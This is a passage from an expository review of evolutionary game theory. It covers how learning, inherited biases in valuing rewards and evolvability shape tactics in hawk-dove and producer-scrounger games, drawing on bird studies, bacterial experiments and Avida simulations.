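With four neighbours each, both fast and slow learners became strongly polarised, though the slow ones took longer. When everybody interacted with everybody, slow learners remained fairly alike, because each was averaging over a long history of nearly identical rewards. Fast learners still polarised, but an individual's current tactic predicted its tactic over the next few hundred rounds less well than it did among learners with few neighbours. A researcher who recorded such a group only once would see specialists and might not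 notice how often they switched roles.

Polarisation was more extreme and lasted much longer under a second rule, actor-critic learning. The learner keeps a preference between the two tactics and a single estimate of its overall reward. When a tactic brings more than that estimate, the preference shifts towards it. After many rounds the preference becomes so strong that the learner hardly tries the other tactic. Leimar and colleagues suspect that this is unrealistic, because such learners take longer than real animals to adjust when an experimenter swaps which option brings the reward.

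In nutmeg mannikins, which are small finches, a learned specialisation lasted only briefly after the birds changed flocks. Morand-Ferron and colleagues put the birds that scrounged most into flocks together, and did the same with those that scrounged least. According to *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game*, the two kinds of flock ended up with the same frequencies of producing and scrounging after about three days. The former scroungers' attachment to scrounging was a habit that lasted only until they had sampled the new flock.

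Competition doesn't always make learners diverge, either. House sparrows diversified when food ran out and they already knew how to open the feeding wells. But *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity* reports that sparrows under the same competition tended to copy one another and missed food when the task was harder at the start. Great tits also conformed strongly in how they opened a puzzle box that never ran out of food. Dubois (2026), in *The illusion of conformity*, adds that animals learning independently can become alike when standing out puts them at a disadvantage, for instance because predators pick out the odd one. In that case the reward favours the common behaviour and doesn't reverse as the behaviour spreads.

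### The advantage of not budging

So far each learner has adapted to the others. But the others are adapting too, which gives an advantage to an individual that doesn't.

McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, illustrate this with five players who repeatedly choose between two actions. Each earns the number of other players who chose the other action. If everyone chooses at random with equal probability, an average of two of the four other players choose the opposite action, so each player earns 2 on average. A player who changes its own probabilities still earns the same average.

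Now let one player always choose the second action while the other four learn. Suppose each learner chooses the second action with probability q. A learner who picks the first action is opposite the constant player and, on average, 3q of the other three learners, so it earns 3q + 1. A learner who picks the second action earns 3(1 − q). Learning stops shifting the probabilities when the two are equal:

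3q + 1 = 3(1 − q), so q = 1/3

The constant player now has 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 players opposite it on average, and earns 2.67 instead of 2, because the others have learned from its constant play to choose the opposite action more often. More generally, a player who chooses the second action with probability m earns 2 + (8/3)(m − ½)², so it earns more the further m is from one half in either direction. In the ESS calculation for hawk-dove, where the opponents didn't learn, a similar squared term put the newcomer at a disadvantage.

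The learners in this game lose nothing. Each still earns 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 2, so the constant player gains from their flexibility without making them poorer. Nor can everyone gain by being stubborn. The same arithmetic gives these results when several players always choose the second action:

| Players who always choose the second action | What each of them earns | What each learner earns |
|---|---|---|
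| 1 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

Commitment to a particular action is itself negatively frequency dependent. It benefits a learner while most of the group is willing to adjust, but becomes a disadvantage once too many others have committed to the same action.

This calculation assumes the end result of learning. McNamara and colleagues checked it by simulating groups of ten that chose between two feeding patches, each less rewarding the more crowded it was. When the others chose at random and never learned, a newcomer got the same reward whatever its fixed probability of choosing each patch. When the others learned, the newcomer did worst if it chose each patch half the time, and better the more it favoured either one. Favouring one patch more strongly helped in two ways, because it also made the others learn faster.

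Economists study a related advantage in Stackelberg games, where one player moves first and the other responds. The first player may choose an action that would be a poor reply to the second player's present behaviour, because the second player will change. Dingemanse and Wolf describe a version in the hawk-dove game, where some individuals watch how others fight and respond accordingly. The presence of these observers favours individuals that always play hawk or always play dove, and models of this process lead to populations containing all three types.

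### Valuing a tactic above what it pays

A learner that overvalues one of its options could get the advantage of consistency without being inflexible. McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021) tested this in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*. They first simulated 1,500 groups of ten playing hawk-dove, with every payoff one lower than in the earlier table, and had the individuals learn from their true payoffs.

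In nearly every group, hawk ended up making up about half of play, and most individuals played the same tactic nearly all the time. Habitual hawks and habitual doves both earned more per round from their usual tactic than from the other one. So these learners had become specialists without overvaluing anything, because each preferred the tactic that was better for it in that group. If an experimenter froze a habitual hawk's estimates and moved it to a group full of hawks, the estimates would be wrong, but only because they were out of date, and the learner would correct them once it could learn again.

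The hawks still earned more than the doves, as in the group of ten above. McNamara and colleagues then introduced an individual that overvalued the contested resource relative to the cost of injury. It played hawk more often than its true payoffs justified, so the others learned to play hawk less, and it earned more than they did. When the researchers made this bias heritable, it spread to the whole population. After 10,000 generations, the hawks no longer earned more than the doves, and most individuals would have earned slightly more per round from dove than from hawk. They still wouldn't have gained by playing dove more often, because the rest of the group would have responded by playing hawk.

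The size of the effect is easiest to see in a large population. If everybody overvalued the resource by 20%, hawk and dove would seem equally good when hawk made up 60% of play instead of 50%. Under the original payoff table, a hawk would then earn 1.2 and a dove 1.4, down from 1.5 each. The evolved bias lowered average payoffs in all three games that McNamara and colleagues simulated, including producer-scrounger, where individuals came to overvalue scrounged food.

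Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, found a similar result for joint projects. Individuals who learned how much to contribute could evolve to overestimate the cost of contributing and so contribute less.

In all these simulations, individuals learn which tactic to use, but they inherit the overvaluation rather than learning it through use. Selection produces this bias over generations because each individual's neighbours learn.

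### When the population splits

Distinct types could not emerge in the 2021 model because each offspring's bias was the average of its parents' plus a small random error, which kept producing intermediate individuals. In their 2024 paper, McNamara and colleagues asked whether selection would favour a single level of bias.

They used both of the learning rules described above and gave each its own form of bias. Under action-value learning, individuals could inherit an inflated valuation. If the bias is α, rewards from one action count e^α times their true value and rewards from the other e^−α times. Under actor-critic learning, individuals valued rewards correctly but could inherit an initial preference, so that they began by using one tactic more. The three games were the two feeding patches, producer-scrounger and hawk-dove, all in groups of ten. (In hawk-dove, α inflated the cost of injury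 and shrank the value of the resource.)

In each game, selection moved the average bias towards a particular value, whether the bias started above or below it. In the patches game this value was zero, because the two patches are interchangeable. In producer-scrounger it was an α of about −0.054, which makes scrounged food count for about 11% more than the same food found by searching. The corresponding initial preference for scrounging was much stronger. If it converts to a probability as in Leimar and colleagues' version of the rule, individuals would produce in only about 6% of their first rounds.

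In the patches and producer-scrounger games, the value that evolution reached was a fitness minimum, meaning that once everyone had it, a mutant with either more or less bias did better. Selection still moves the average towards this value, because when most individuals lean too far towards scrounging, one that leans less does better. Once the average is balanced, an individual that leans either way benefits, because it encourages its neighbours to do the opposite.

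McNamara and colleagues then simulated 50,000 generations of evolution in the producer-scrounger game, with each offspring inheriting its bias from a single parent. Under action-value learning, three types evolved: one that overvalued scrounged food, one that overvalued food it had found itself, and one with little bias. Under actor-critic learning, two types evolved, one that began by scrounging heavily and one with almost no initial preference.

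The flexible types probably survive because commitment is risky. An individual with a strong bias does well if its neighbours lean the other way, but it may find itself in a group that shares its bias. (Whether selection keeps the ability to learn at all also depends on what learning costs.)

By the end of a simulated lifetime, most of the unbiased individuals had also become specialists, in whichever tactic their group and chance had led them to. An observer could not tell the two types apart by their behaviour at that point. Moving individuals to new groups and letting them learn again would be a better test, because those that overvalue scrounging would tend to return to it, while the unbiased ones might settle on either tactic.

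### Where the effect weakens

The advantage of consistency shrinks as the group grows. In a group of G players with the payoffs of the five-player example, the constant player earns a fraction 1/(G − 2) more than it would otherwise. That is a third more in a group of five, an eighth more in a group of ten and only 2% more in a group of fifty. Likewise, in the 2021 simulations, the evolved bias was substantial in small groups and had almost disappeared in groups of fifty.

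The group also has to stay together long enough for neighbours to learn and for the individual that taught them to benefit. The great tits only partly meet this condition, because their flocks, which averaged about eight birds, kept splitting and merging. Aplin and Morand-Ferron's explanation, that practice improves skill, fits the tits better than commitment does because it doesn't require stable neighbours.

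In hawk-dove the pressure to split was very weak, but it grew when McNamara and colleagues let fighting ability evolve as well. Without learning, ability settled at a level where both stronger and weaker mutants did worse. With learning, weaker fighters could invade, because they avoided the loss of fitness that comes with strength and soon learned not to play hawk. Their advantage became large if they also started with a tendency to play dove. But McNamara and colleagues built the link between weakness and that tendency into the model and didn't show that it would evolve.

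How the bias is inherited matters just as much. When offspring had two parents and inherited a blend of their biases, the population's biases stayed clustered around a single value, close to the one at which every mutant does better. Most animals that play these games have two parents, so distinct types would need a different genetic basis, such as one gene with a large effect or a block of genes inherited together. The side-blotched lizards' colour gene, which has two versions, shows that such a basis can exist, but nobody has connected it to a bias in how the lizards value rewards.

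Individuals that can learn in more complex ways may have no reason to split into types. In *Competition for resources can promote the divergence of social learning phenotypes*, Gilman, Johnson and Smolla (2020) modelled foragers that differed in how often they learned from others. The population divided into types when some foods were much better than others and rewards changed moderately quickly. It stayed undivided if individuals could follow sufficiently complex rules about when to copy.

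Nearly all the evidence for evolved overvaluation comes from simulation. McNamara and colleagues analysed simplified cases algebraically, including the five-player game, but they have no general proof because learning is too complicated to solve exactly. They found the effect in simulations with two learning rules and two forms of bias, and in the patches game it hardly depended on how many rounds the individuals had to learn. An experimenter could test for overvaluation in living animals by offering habitual scroungers and producers the same choice between foods when they were alone, with no neighbours to influence. One food would have to remind them of scrounging and the other of searching.

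## When does selection keep the ability to learn?

Selection keeps the ability to learn only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A reward that keeps reversing seems to favour learners, because an animal that can only play hawk does badly whenever hawks are common, while one that notices the change can switch to dove. But real learning takes time and mistakes, and it needs a brain that uses energy. An animal born with the right behaviour avoids these drawbacks, which were mostly absent for the learners described so far.

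Selection may not keep the ability to learn in a large hawk-dove population. Once half the population plays hawk, both tactics yield 1.5, so an animal gains nothing by learning which is better. Learning helps at that point only if the animal can tell its opponents apart.

### Learners that pay a price

Smead and Zollman (2009) gave learners this ability in *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*. In their model, two players meet and play the same game many times. A learner works out its opponent's strategy by watching it play, then uses the best reply. Two learners settle on a Nash equilibrium, each equally likely to get the better role. Meetings last long enough that early mistakes don't matter, but being able to learn lowers a learner's payoff by a fixed amount c in every meeting.

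In rock-paper-scissors, a learner beats anyone who always plays the same move, and so earns 1 − c, where c is the payoff lost to learning. Two learners end up playing each move a third of the time, and each earns −c. A player who always plays rock can't invade a population of learners, because they soon answer with paper and it earns −1. But a player born with the even mixture can invade, because no reply does better than any other against it. It earns 0 against learners, while they earn −c against both it and one another. Since it is always c ahead, the learners die out, leaving a population that plays the even mixture without having learned it.

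Learners can still do very well for a while. Let P be the share of specialists, meaning players who stick to one move. A learner earns P − c on average and a born mixer earns 0, so learners do better than mixers as long as P is greater than c. But specialists lose to learners and become rarer. Suppose c is 0.2 and the population starts with 90% specialists, split equally among the moves, 5% learners and 5% mixers. Under the replicator equation, learners rise to 85% of the population, by which time only 3% are specialists. Then learners decline towards zero and mixers take over.

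Smead and Zollman found a similar rise and fall in other games, with 0.1 deducted from learners' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner defects against everybody, which earns a high payoff while there are cooperators to exploit. A born defector behaves the same way without the deduction, and eventually replaces the learner. Biologists call this the Simpson-Baldwin effect. Selection first favours the ability to acquire a behaviour, and later favours individuals that inherit the behaviour.

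Learners may not disappear from rock-paper-scissors permanently. In a population of mixers, a specialist who plays rock earns 0, the same as everyone else, so specialists can drift back in. If their share passes c, a new learner would again do better than the mixers. The outcome can also depend on what learners do when every reply is equally good. In a variant where paper wins 2 from rock instead of 1, learners can hold out against the equilibrium mixture if c is below 1/6 and they break ties by choosing the move that hurts the opponent most. Smead and Zollman consider this a bizarre way to learn, and learners that break ties at random can't hold out.

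### Hawks, doves and learners

In hawk-dove, learners can persist alongside hawks. Smead and Zollman use the payoffs from the table in the first section. A learner plays dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove. When two learners meet, one ends up playing hawk and the other dove, so they average 2 before subtracting the cost of learning.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a learner |
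|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dove | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Learner | 1 − c | 3 − c | 2 − c |

A learner can invade the old balance of half hawks and half doves, where it earns 2 − c while everyone else earns 1.5. As learners spread, doves suffer, because learners attack them just as hawks do. Suppose the doves have gone, and let h be the share of hawks. Hawks and learners do equally well when

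3(1 − h) = (1 − c)h + (2 − c)(1 − h), so h = (1 + c)/2

With c at 0.2, the population settles at 60% hawks and 40% learners, all earning 1.2. Hawks would earn less than learners if their share were higher, and more if it were lower. A dove can't invade because it would earn only 1 against either type.

This changes if learning lowers a learner's payoff enough. Hawks and learners each earn 1.5(1 − c) when they are in balance, which falls to 1 when c reaches 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, all three types coexist, and above 1/2 the learners disappear. Even a small c lowers everyone's payoff. At c = 0.2, everyone earns 0.3 less than in the original population of hawks and doves, although c is deducted only from learners.

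Hawks benefit from the learners' flexibility, much as the constant player in the previous section benefited from neighbours that adjusted to it. In the freezing test, some individuals in this population would show a fixed habit and others a response to their opponents. However, the balance is stable only among these three types. A newcomer that played hawk 60% of the time would earn 1.28, because learners would find that retreating was their best reply, and because it would lose less than a full hawk when it met hawks.

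Smead and Zollman proved that, if learning reduces the payoffs of learners alone, a population made up entirely of learners is not an ESS in any symmetric two-player, two-strategy game. Some fixed strategy can always exploit the learners' adaptation or match their behaviour without the reduction in payoff. In a second model, learners instead used the wrong action in a fixed fraction of rounds. Considering only pure strategies, they found that learners were stable in some coordination games but in no other games. This stability required mistakes so frequent that the best reply to the learners' intended behaviour was no longer the best reply to their actual behaviour.

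The result could be different if learning harmed others more than the learner, as it may when a learner tries out actions at the start of a meeting. Learning can be stable if non-learners lose more than learners do from meeting a learner, but Smead and Zollman doubt that this is common. They conclude that learning needs variation from outside the population, such as payoffs that change over time.

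*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) gives an example of such variation, in which players keep encountering new strategic situations. Players who can learn what others want can use that knowledge in a situation they have never seen, because the others still want the same things. Less sophisticated players can't do this, so those who can have a clear advantage, even if the ability has a small drawback.

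### Producers, scroungers and a disagreement

In a foraging flock, the rewards of scrounging depend on how many other birds scrounge. A 2010 model began with a population of birds that either searched for food or scrounged what others had found, with fixed probabilities, and then introduced a mutant that could adjust its use of the two tactics to local conditions. The mutant spread at first, but learners always settled as a minority, regardless of the population's size or how fast the environment changed.

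Once enough members of a population learn, the others gain nothing by learning. Suppose that, in a flock of 100 birds, producing and scrounging have equal payoffs with 30 scroungers in some weeks and with 50 in others. Twenty birds that switch between the tactics can keep the payoffs equal every week if, of the other 80, 30 scrounge for life and 50 produce for life. Those 80 do as well as the birds that switch, without giving up anything to learn, so a 21st learner would gain nothing.

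Katsnelson, Motro and colleagues (2012) reached a different conclusion in *Evolution of learned strategy choice in a frequency-dependent game*, which simulated the evolution of two learning rules in the same game. Learning spread to the whole population when the environment fluctuated enough or when the players differed physically. The physical differences mattered most when the environment was stable or changed only mildly. Without enough fluctuation or such differences, evolution usually fixed an innate choice of tactic.

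The two models' results may differ partly because the models represent learning differently. The mutant in the 2010 model could choose the best mix of tactics for its local conditions. In Katsnelson and colleagues' simulation, a bird had to find a good tactic by following a learning rule. Such learners take time to rebalance the payoffs after a change, and until they do, another learner can profit from the unequal payoffs. But each bird is also learning about a flock that is still learning. Katsnelson and colleagues suggest that this confuses learners about which of two tactics is right when nothing else distinguishes them.

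Physical differences give a bird something more lasting to learn. A bird that is unusually good at snatching food has a reason to scrounge regardless of what its neighbours learn. The great tits in Wytham Woods, where birds that were slow to learn the sliding door tended to scrounge, may have been in a similar position. But physical differences don't explain the disagreement about environmental change. In the 2010 model, fixed players remained the majority at every rate of change tested, while Katsnelson and colleagues found that enough fluctuation made learning universal.

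The two models do agree that selection is unlikely to make every bird a learner when conditions are stable and the birds are alike. *Decision Making by Learning Rules in a Frequency Dependent Task* (Afshar, 2015) reports the same result in simulated populations of 90 foragers. Some inherited a single tactic, some inherited a probability of using each tactic, and some learned by updating estimates of what each tactic yielded. In a constant environment, the birds with a single inherited tactic came to dominate within 500 generations. When Afshar ran the simulation with only the birds that inherited a probability, they too evolved to scrounge either almost always or almost never.

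Living birds nevertheless adjust when their surroundings change. Afshar tested captive zebra finches in four flocks of five. In one treatment, each of six food patches held 10 seeds. In the other, two held 5, two held 10 and two held 15. The average was the same, but Afshar's learning model predicted more scrounging when patches varied. By the fifth day, a typical finch found about 70% of its patches by joining others when the patches varied, and about 50% when they didn't. Scrounging rose gradually with varied patches and fell slightly with uniform ones, as expected if the birds were learning.

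The finches that scrounged most in one treatment also tended to scrounge most in the other, with a correlation of 0.83. Afshar suggests that quick learners may have responded to the change first and restored the balance, so slower ones had no need to try anything else. That would be the 2010 model's mechanism operating within a few days rather than over generations. But the experiment didn't measure how fast each bird learned, and a lasting difference in skill could produce the same pattern.

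Selection may also favour different kinds of learning in different birds. In the simulations in *Co-evolution of learning complexity and social foraging strategies*, a complex learning rule evolved alongside independent searching for food, while a simpler rule evolved in foragers that both searched and followed others. The complex rule needs many learning steps before it becomes useful, and scroungers usually don't get enough of them.

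### How many need to respond

An animal can also respond to its surroundings without learning, by following an inherited rule such as "go to the lake if the fish are plentiful". The value of responding still falls as more animals do it. Cavailles and colleagues identify this idea as central to several earlier models, and their own model shows how many responsive animals a population can support.

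Their animals choose between two food sources. Source A always holds one unit of food per member of the population. Source B sometimes holds a small amount per member, λ, and sometimes a large amount, η. Animals at the same source share its food equally. Each animal can always go to A, always go to B, or check B first and go there only when food is plentiful. If the population is large and checking costs almost nothing, the shares at equilibrium are:

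- always A: 1/(1 + η)
- always B: λ/(1 + λ)
- responsive: (η − λ)/[(1 + η)(1 + λ)]

If B holds 0.5 units in bad times and 2 in good times, each type makes up a third of the population. In bad times, two thirds of the animals share one unit at A and one third share half a unit at B, so every animal gets 1.5. In good times the responsive third moves to B, and every animal gets 3. Only the responsive animals move, but they eat no more than the others. If there were more of them, they would overcrowd whichever source they chose.

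These shares don't depend on how often good times come, as long as checking barely reduces the payoff. If checking reduces the payoff by 0.2, less than a tenth of an average meal, and good and bad times are equally likely, the responsive share drops from 33% to about 24%.

Larger swings in food increase the share of responsive animals. When B alternates between 0.1 and 10, they make up 82% of the population. A similar effect could help explain why Katsnelson and colleagues found universal learning when the environment fluctuated enough, since few animals that never adjust would remain under very large swings. But it can't settle the dispute, because these animals read a reliable signal, while foragers in the producer-scrounger models have to discover which tactic works better.

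The formulas don't specify whether the same animals respond every time. They could be the same animals, because responding may get easier with practice, like the other tactics Dingemanse and Wolf describe.

### How closely to follow the rewards

Selection can also act on how strongly a learner reacts to differences in payoff. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied pairs of players who repeatedly reconsider their actions. At each step, one player compares its current payoff with what it would have earned by switching while the other player stayed put. It switches with probability

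1/(1 + e^(−β × gain))

β is the player's sensitivity. At β = 0, the player switches half the time, whatever the payoffs. At a very high β, the player almost always switches when doing so raises its payoff and almost never switches otherwise.

The model puts no direct penalty on greater sensitivity, and in most prisoner's dilemmas sensitivity increases indefinitely, even though the players' payoffs fall as they get better at finding defection. But it often stops increasing in the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as hawk-dove. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other did the shovelling. In hawk-dove terms, a hawk in the main example gets 1.5 against a dove, while the dove gets 0.1. Two doves get 1 each, and two hawks get 0 each.

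Suppose a player with β = 2 is the dove and its more sensitive opponent is the hawk. The dove loses only 0.1 by switching, so it switches 45% of the time it reconsiders. Both players are then hawks earning nothing, and the more sensitive one is likely to back down, which leaves the noisier player in the better role. The noisier player would lose 0.5 by switching back, so it does that only 27% of the time it reconsiders. Its sensitive opponent hardly ever gives up the hawk's role voluntarily, but the noisier player pushes it out.

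Calculating the long-run averages from this rule gives the following payoffs to the player on the left:

| | Opponent with β = 2 | Opponent with β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Player with β = 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| Player with β = 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

Each player does slightly better when its sensitivity is the opposite of its opponent's. Sensitivity is therefore negatively frequency dependent in this example, just as hawk and dove are.

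When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve from zero in this game, it rose to about 5.58 and stayed there, because neither noisier nor more sensitive mutants can invade at that value. A dove facing a hawk still switches at a loss 36% of the time it reconsiders, while a hawk facing a dove does so only 6% of the time. Selection favours the dove's switches because of how the opponent will react, even though they can look like poor learning.

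Noise helps in this way when a learner loses less payoff by leaving the worse role than by leaving the better one. That condition fails in the hawk-dove table from the first section, where leaving either role lowers the payoff by exactly 1, so sensitivity should keep increasing there. A reversing reward therefore isn't enough by itself to favour noisy learning.

In some stag hunts, the population split into one group that became highly sensitive and another that chose almost at random, and average payoffs eventually rose. Finite sensitivities also evolved in some three-player games, and in some games under each of four other learning rules, although the games in which selection favoured noise varied considerably from rule to rule. All these results assume that sensitivity evolves much more slowly than players change their actions, so a noisy learner has time to benefit from its opponent's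 adjustments.

The same separation of timescales matters when selection acts on what learners try to achieve. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of learners. Selfish learners accept any change that raises their own payoff. The other kind tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players earn similar amounts, and to reduce the difference when they don't. In the repeated snowdrift game, two selfish learners often end up with one always cooperating and the other always defecting. When a selfish learner is paired with the other kind, the two usually both cooperate or take turns.

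Selfish learning had the advantage when learning rules evolved about as fast as the strategies they produced. When the rules evolved more slowly, the second kind of learner could invade in many of the games, because a rule's success then depended on the outcome it eventually produced for both players.

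## Can repeated reversal change how a lineage changes?

An organism that can't learn may still leave descendants that cope with a reversal, if some of them mutate into the type that now does better. Biologists call this capacity to produce useful heritable variation "evolvability". Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, describe it as a disposition, which a lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants) can have without showing it. Two lineages can therefore behave identically now but differ in how readily their descendants change after the next reversal.

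The replicator equation tracks only the shares of the strategies, so it cannot represent a difference in how lineages change. In living things, though, many different DNA sequences can produce the same behaviour, so a lineage's behaviour can cycle while its DNA keeps changing.

### Why selection among individuals can miss it

Selection among individuals favours whatever reproduces best now. The simplest way to become more evolvable is to mutate more often, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Frequent mutation does harm immediately, but its benefit may take many generations to appear, and by then competitors may have eliminated the lineage.

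*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* gives an idea of the delay. The experiments used Avida, a virtual world of small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Each population evolved at one of 15 fixed mutation rates. Before generation 50, the fittest populations had the lowest rate, one mutation per 100,000 offspring. From about generation 230 onwards, the fittest had about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When the programs could evolve their own mutation rates, selection did not produce the rate that was best in the long run.

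Selection among lineages can succeed where selection among individuals fails. Suppose every lineage has to produce a new type after each reversal or die out. One kind of lineage does so 74% of the time and another 90%. Luck can easily hide this difference at a single reversal, but after ten reversals only 5% of the first kind survive, compared with 35% of the second. If the survivors' descendants fill the vacant places, the second kind takes over, even if its members never reproduce faster than the others.

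Biologists disagree about how often this happens. In *How bias in the production of phenotypic variation shapes and is shaped*, Barnett (2022) explains that this requires lineages to coexist long enough for their different potentials to produce different organisms. Critics think such conditions are rare and that evolvability is usually a by-product of something else.

### Bacteria that had to switch or die

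Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, created these conditions in the laboratory with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a vial of broth that nobody shakes, the cells soon use up the dissolved oxygen, and more enters only at the surface. Mutants that overproduce cellulose then have an advantage, because it glues them together into a floating mat. Once there is a mat, though, a mutant that makes no cellulose can live in it without paying for the glue. Such mutants spread, and eventually the mat collapses. Each type therefore creates the conditions that favour the other. (The second type is called "smooth" here, after the look of its colonies.)

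Barnett and colleagues made this a test that lineages had to pass repeatedly. They started a vial with one mat-forming type, left it for six days, then spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for smooth colonies. If they found any, they used one to start a fresh vial, where mat-formers had three days to appear. Since each vial began with a single colony, the other type had to arise by a new mutation every time. When a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

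The experiment used four metapopulations, each of eight lineages competing for eight places. The founders came from an earlier, similar experiment.

| Metapopulation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | A lineage with a broken DNA-repair gene, *mutS*, took over. It mutated about 300 times as often as normal throughout its genome. |
| B | A lineage with one extremely mutable gene took over. Its overall mutation rate did not change. |
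| C | A lineage with a different broken repair gene, *uvrD*, took over. It mutated about 350 times as often as normal throughout its genome. |
| D | All eight lineages failed at the 48th transition from one type to the other. |

According to Barnett, metapopulation D died out because its smooth cells had begun to form mats to some degree. This reduced the advantage of true mat-formers, which did not become common enough to show up on the plates. He replayed the ending twice and got the same result. D's smooth cells had partly escaped the reversal by doing some of both jobs, but this counted as a failure under the experiment's rules.

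Replacing the failed lineages was essential. Without it, all four metapopulations would have died out early.

### How the mutable gene works

Metapopulation B went through 80 transitions before the experimenters stopped. They identified 548 mutations in 84 genes, and many of the mutations led to dead ends. For example, a cell can easily become smooth by losing a large piece of its cellulose-making genes, but its descendants can't get that piece back when they need to form a mat.

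Over time, a gene called *pflu0185* became the main target, and it accounted for 306 of the 520 successful transitions. In 186 of these, the cell gained or lost copies of the same seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC.

The gene's protein breaks down a signalling molecule that switches on cellulose production. In this lineage, cells were smooth when the protein worked and formed mats when it didn't. Cells read a gene's DNA three letters at a time, so seven extra letters near the start change how all the later letters are grouped and disable the protein. Removing those seven letters restores it.

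The extra letters come from a copying error called slippage:

1. The original gene contains the letters GGTGCCCGGTG, in which GGTG occurs twice, with CCC in between.
2. While the cell is copying its DNA, the new strand sometimes comes loose and reattaches in the wrong place, with its second GGTG lined up where the first one belongs.
3. Copying resumes from there, so the cell copies the next seven letters, CCCGGTG, a second time. The result is GGTGCCCGGTGCCCGGTG.
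4. The gene now has two complete copies of GGTGCCC side by side, which makes further slips much more likely. A slip in one direction removes a copy and repairs the gene, while a slip in the other direction adds copies.

Adding copies can also repair the gene. Three extra copies add 21 letters, and because 21 is divisible by three, the cell reads the rest of the gene correctly again. Lineages with one extra copy repaired the gene 86 times by losing that copy and only three times by gaining two more.

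Barnett and colleagues measured how often such reading errors arose in the gene. The ancestor of all the final survivors had no extra copy, but its rate was already three times the original. One extra copy raised the rate another 150-fold, and five extra copies brought it to more than 10,000 times the original.

As lineages began to use this switch, extinctions fell from 26% per transition to 10%, the two rates in the earlier example. Barnett found that nearly all the improvement was in transitions from mat-forming to smooth, where extinctions fell from 29% to 4%. In the other direction, they fell only from 21% to 15%. The directions differ because a cell can easily lose an extra copy, but the first duplication is much rarer.

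Increased transcription of the gene, the first step in producing its protein, explains the threefold rise that came before any lasting duplication, because heavily transcribed DNA is more prone to mutation. By then the gene had collected 24 mutations, each of which had switched the cells from one type to the other. Some had weakened the protein or reduced its production, turning smooth cells into mat-formers. Later mutations compensated by making cells transcribe the gene more, and transcription eventually rose to 30 times its original level.

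Each of these mutations spread because it helped the cells that carried it at the time. This avoids a standard objection to the evolution of evolvability, that mutations with only a future benefit tend to disappear before the benefit arrives.

### The same behaviour with a different future

In a follow-up experiment, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a mat-forming type with one extra copy. They made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each transition.

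Most lineages became smooth on the first day, usually by losing the extra copy. Every lineage that lost it died out the next day because it could not produce mat-formers again in time. A few had become smooth by gaining copies instead, and their descendants survived to the end of the experiment, ten transitions later. By then they had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

After the first day, both the lineages that would survive and those about to die out were smooth. They differed in how readily they could switch back, but this difference appeared only when they had to change again. Freezing them after the first day and moving them to other vials would not have revealed it.

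Fast switching had another benefit in the main experiment. During the six-day phase, 21% of the transitions that used the repeated sequence came with an additional mutation, compared with 6% of other transitions. Two of these mutations, in genes that control swimming, together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a lineage that switches early has more time to adapt to other aspects of its surroundings.

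The switch was less permanent than a fixed habit. In the main experiment, every lineage that accumulated extra copies later returned to a single copy. The populations were large and had several days to change, so they did not need extreme mutation rates, and selection maintained those rates only when the test became harder.

The bacteria reversed the reward themselves, by using up the oxygen or building a mat, but the experimenters decided when each phase ended and which type had to found the next vial. If they had transferred both types, the one needed next would already have been present, and the lineage would not have needed a new mutation. They also gave every vacant place to a surviving lineage. They call the regime "contrived" and think such strict conditions are rare in nature.

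Disease-causing bacteria may be an exception. They have to survive an immune response, and often only a few cells reach the next stage of an infection, so the survivors have to generate new variety. Many of these bacteria have genes that switch on and off by slippage in repeated sequences. The existence of these genes suggests that selection can produce such switches outside the laboratory, though only one of the four metapopulations in this experiment evolved one.

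### Programs that evolve on a timetable

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) also used Avida but didn't replace failed lineages. Up to 22,500 programs, each 100 instructions long, competed for space for about 30,000 generations. The environment had two states. In each, certain logical tasks doubled a program's computing time, which helped it copy itself faster, while the tasks rewarded in the other state cut its computing time to 80% of the usual amount.

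At first the mutation rate was fixed, at about one mutation per ten offspring. At the end of each run, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program and made every possible change to one or two of its instructions, which produced more than three million mutants. They then counted the mutants that were perfectly adapted to the opposite state. These are the median results from 20 runs of each kind:

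| Environment | Mutants adapted to the opposite state |
|---|---|
| Always the same state | 1 |
| Random new combination of rewarded tasks about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Switched between the two states about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switched between the two states about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

The programs in the last row had evolved so that about 1.5% of these small changes would turn them into the opposite type. When the environment switched, the line of descent that led to the final program typically adapted in less than one generation, presumably because suitable mutants were already present. The random environment changed just as often, but it didn't have this effect because past changes were a poor guide to future ones.

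Kumawat and colleagues then let the mutation rate evolve too. When the rate started at 0.001 per instruction, it fell to about 0.000007 in the constant environment but only to about 0.0009 when the two states alternated every 30 generations. When it started at 0.0001, it nearly doubled in the alternating environment.

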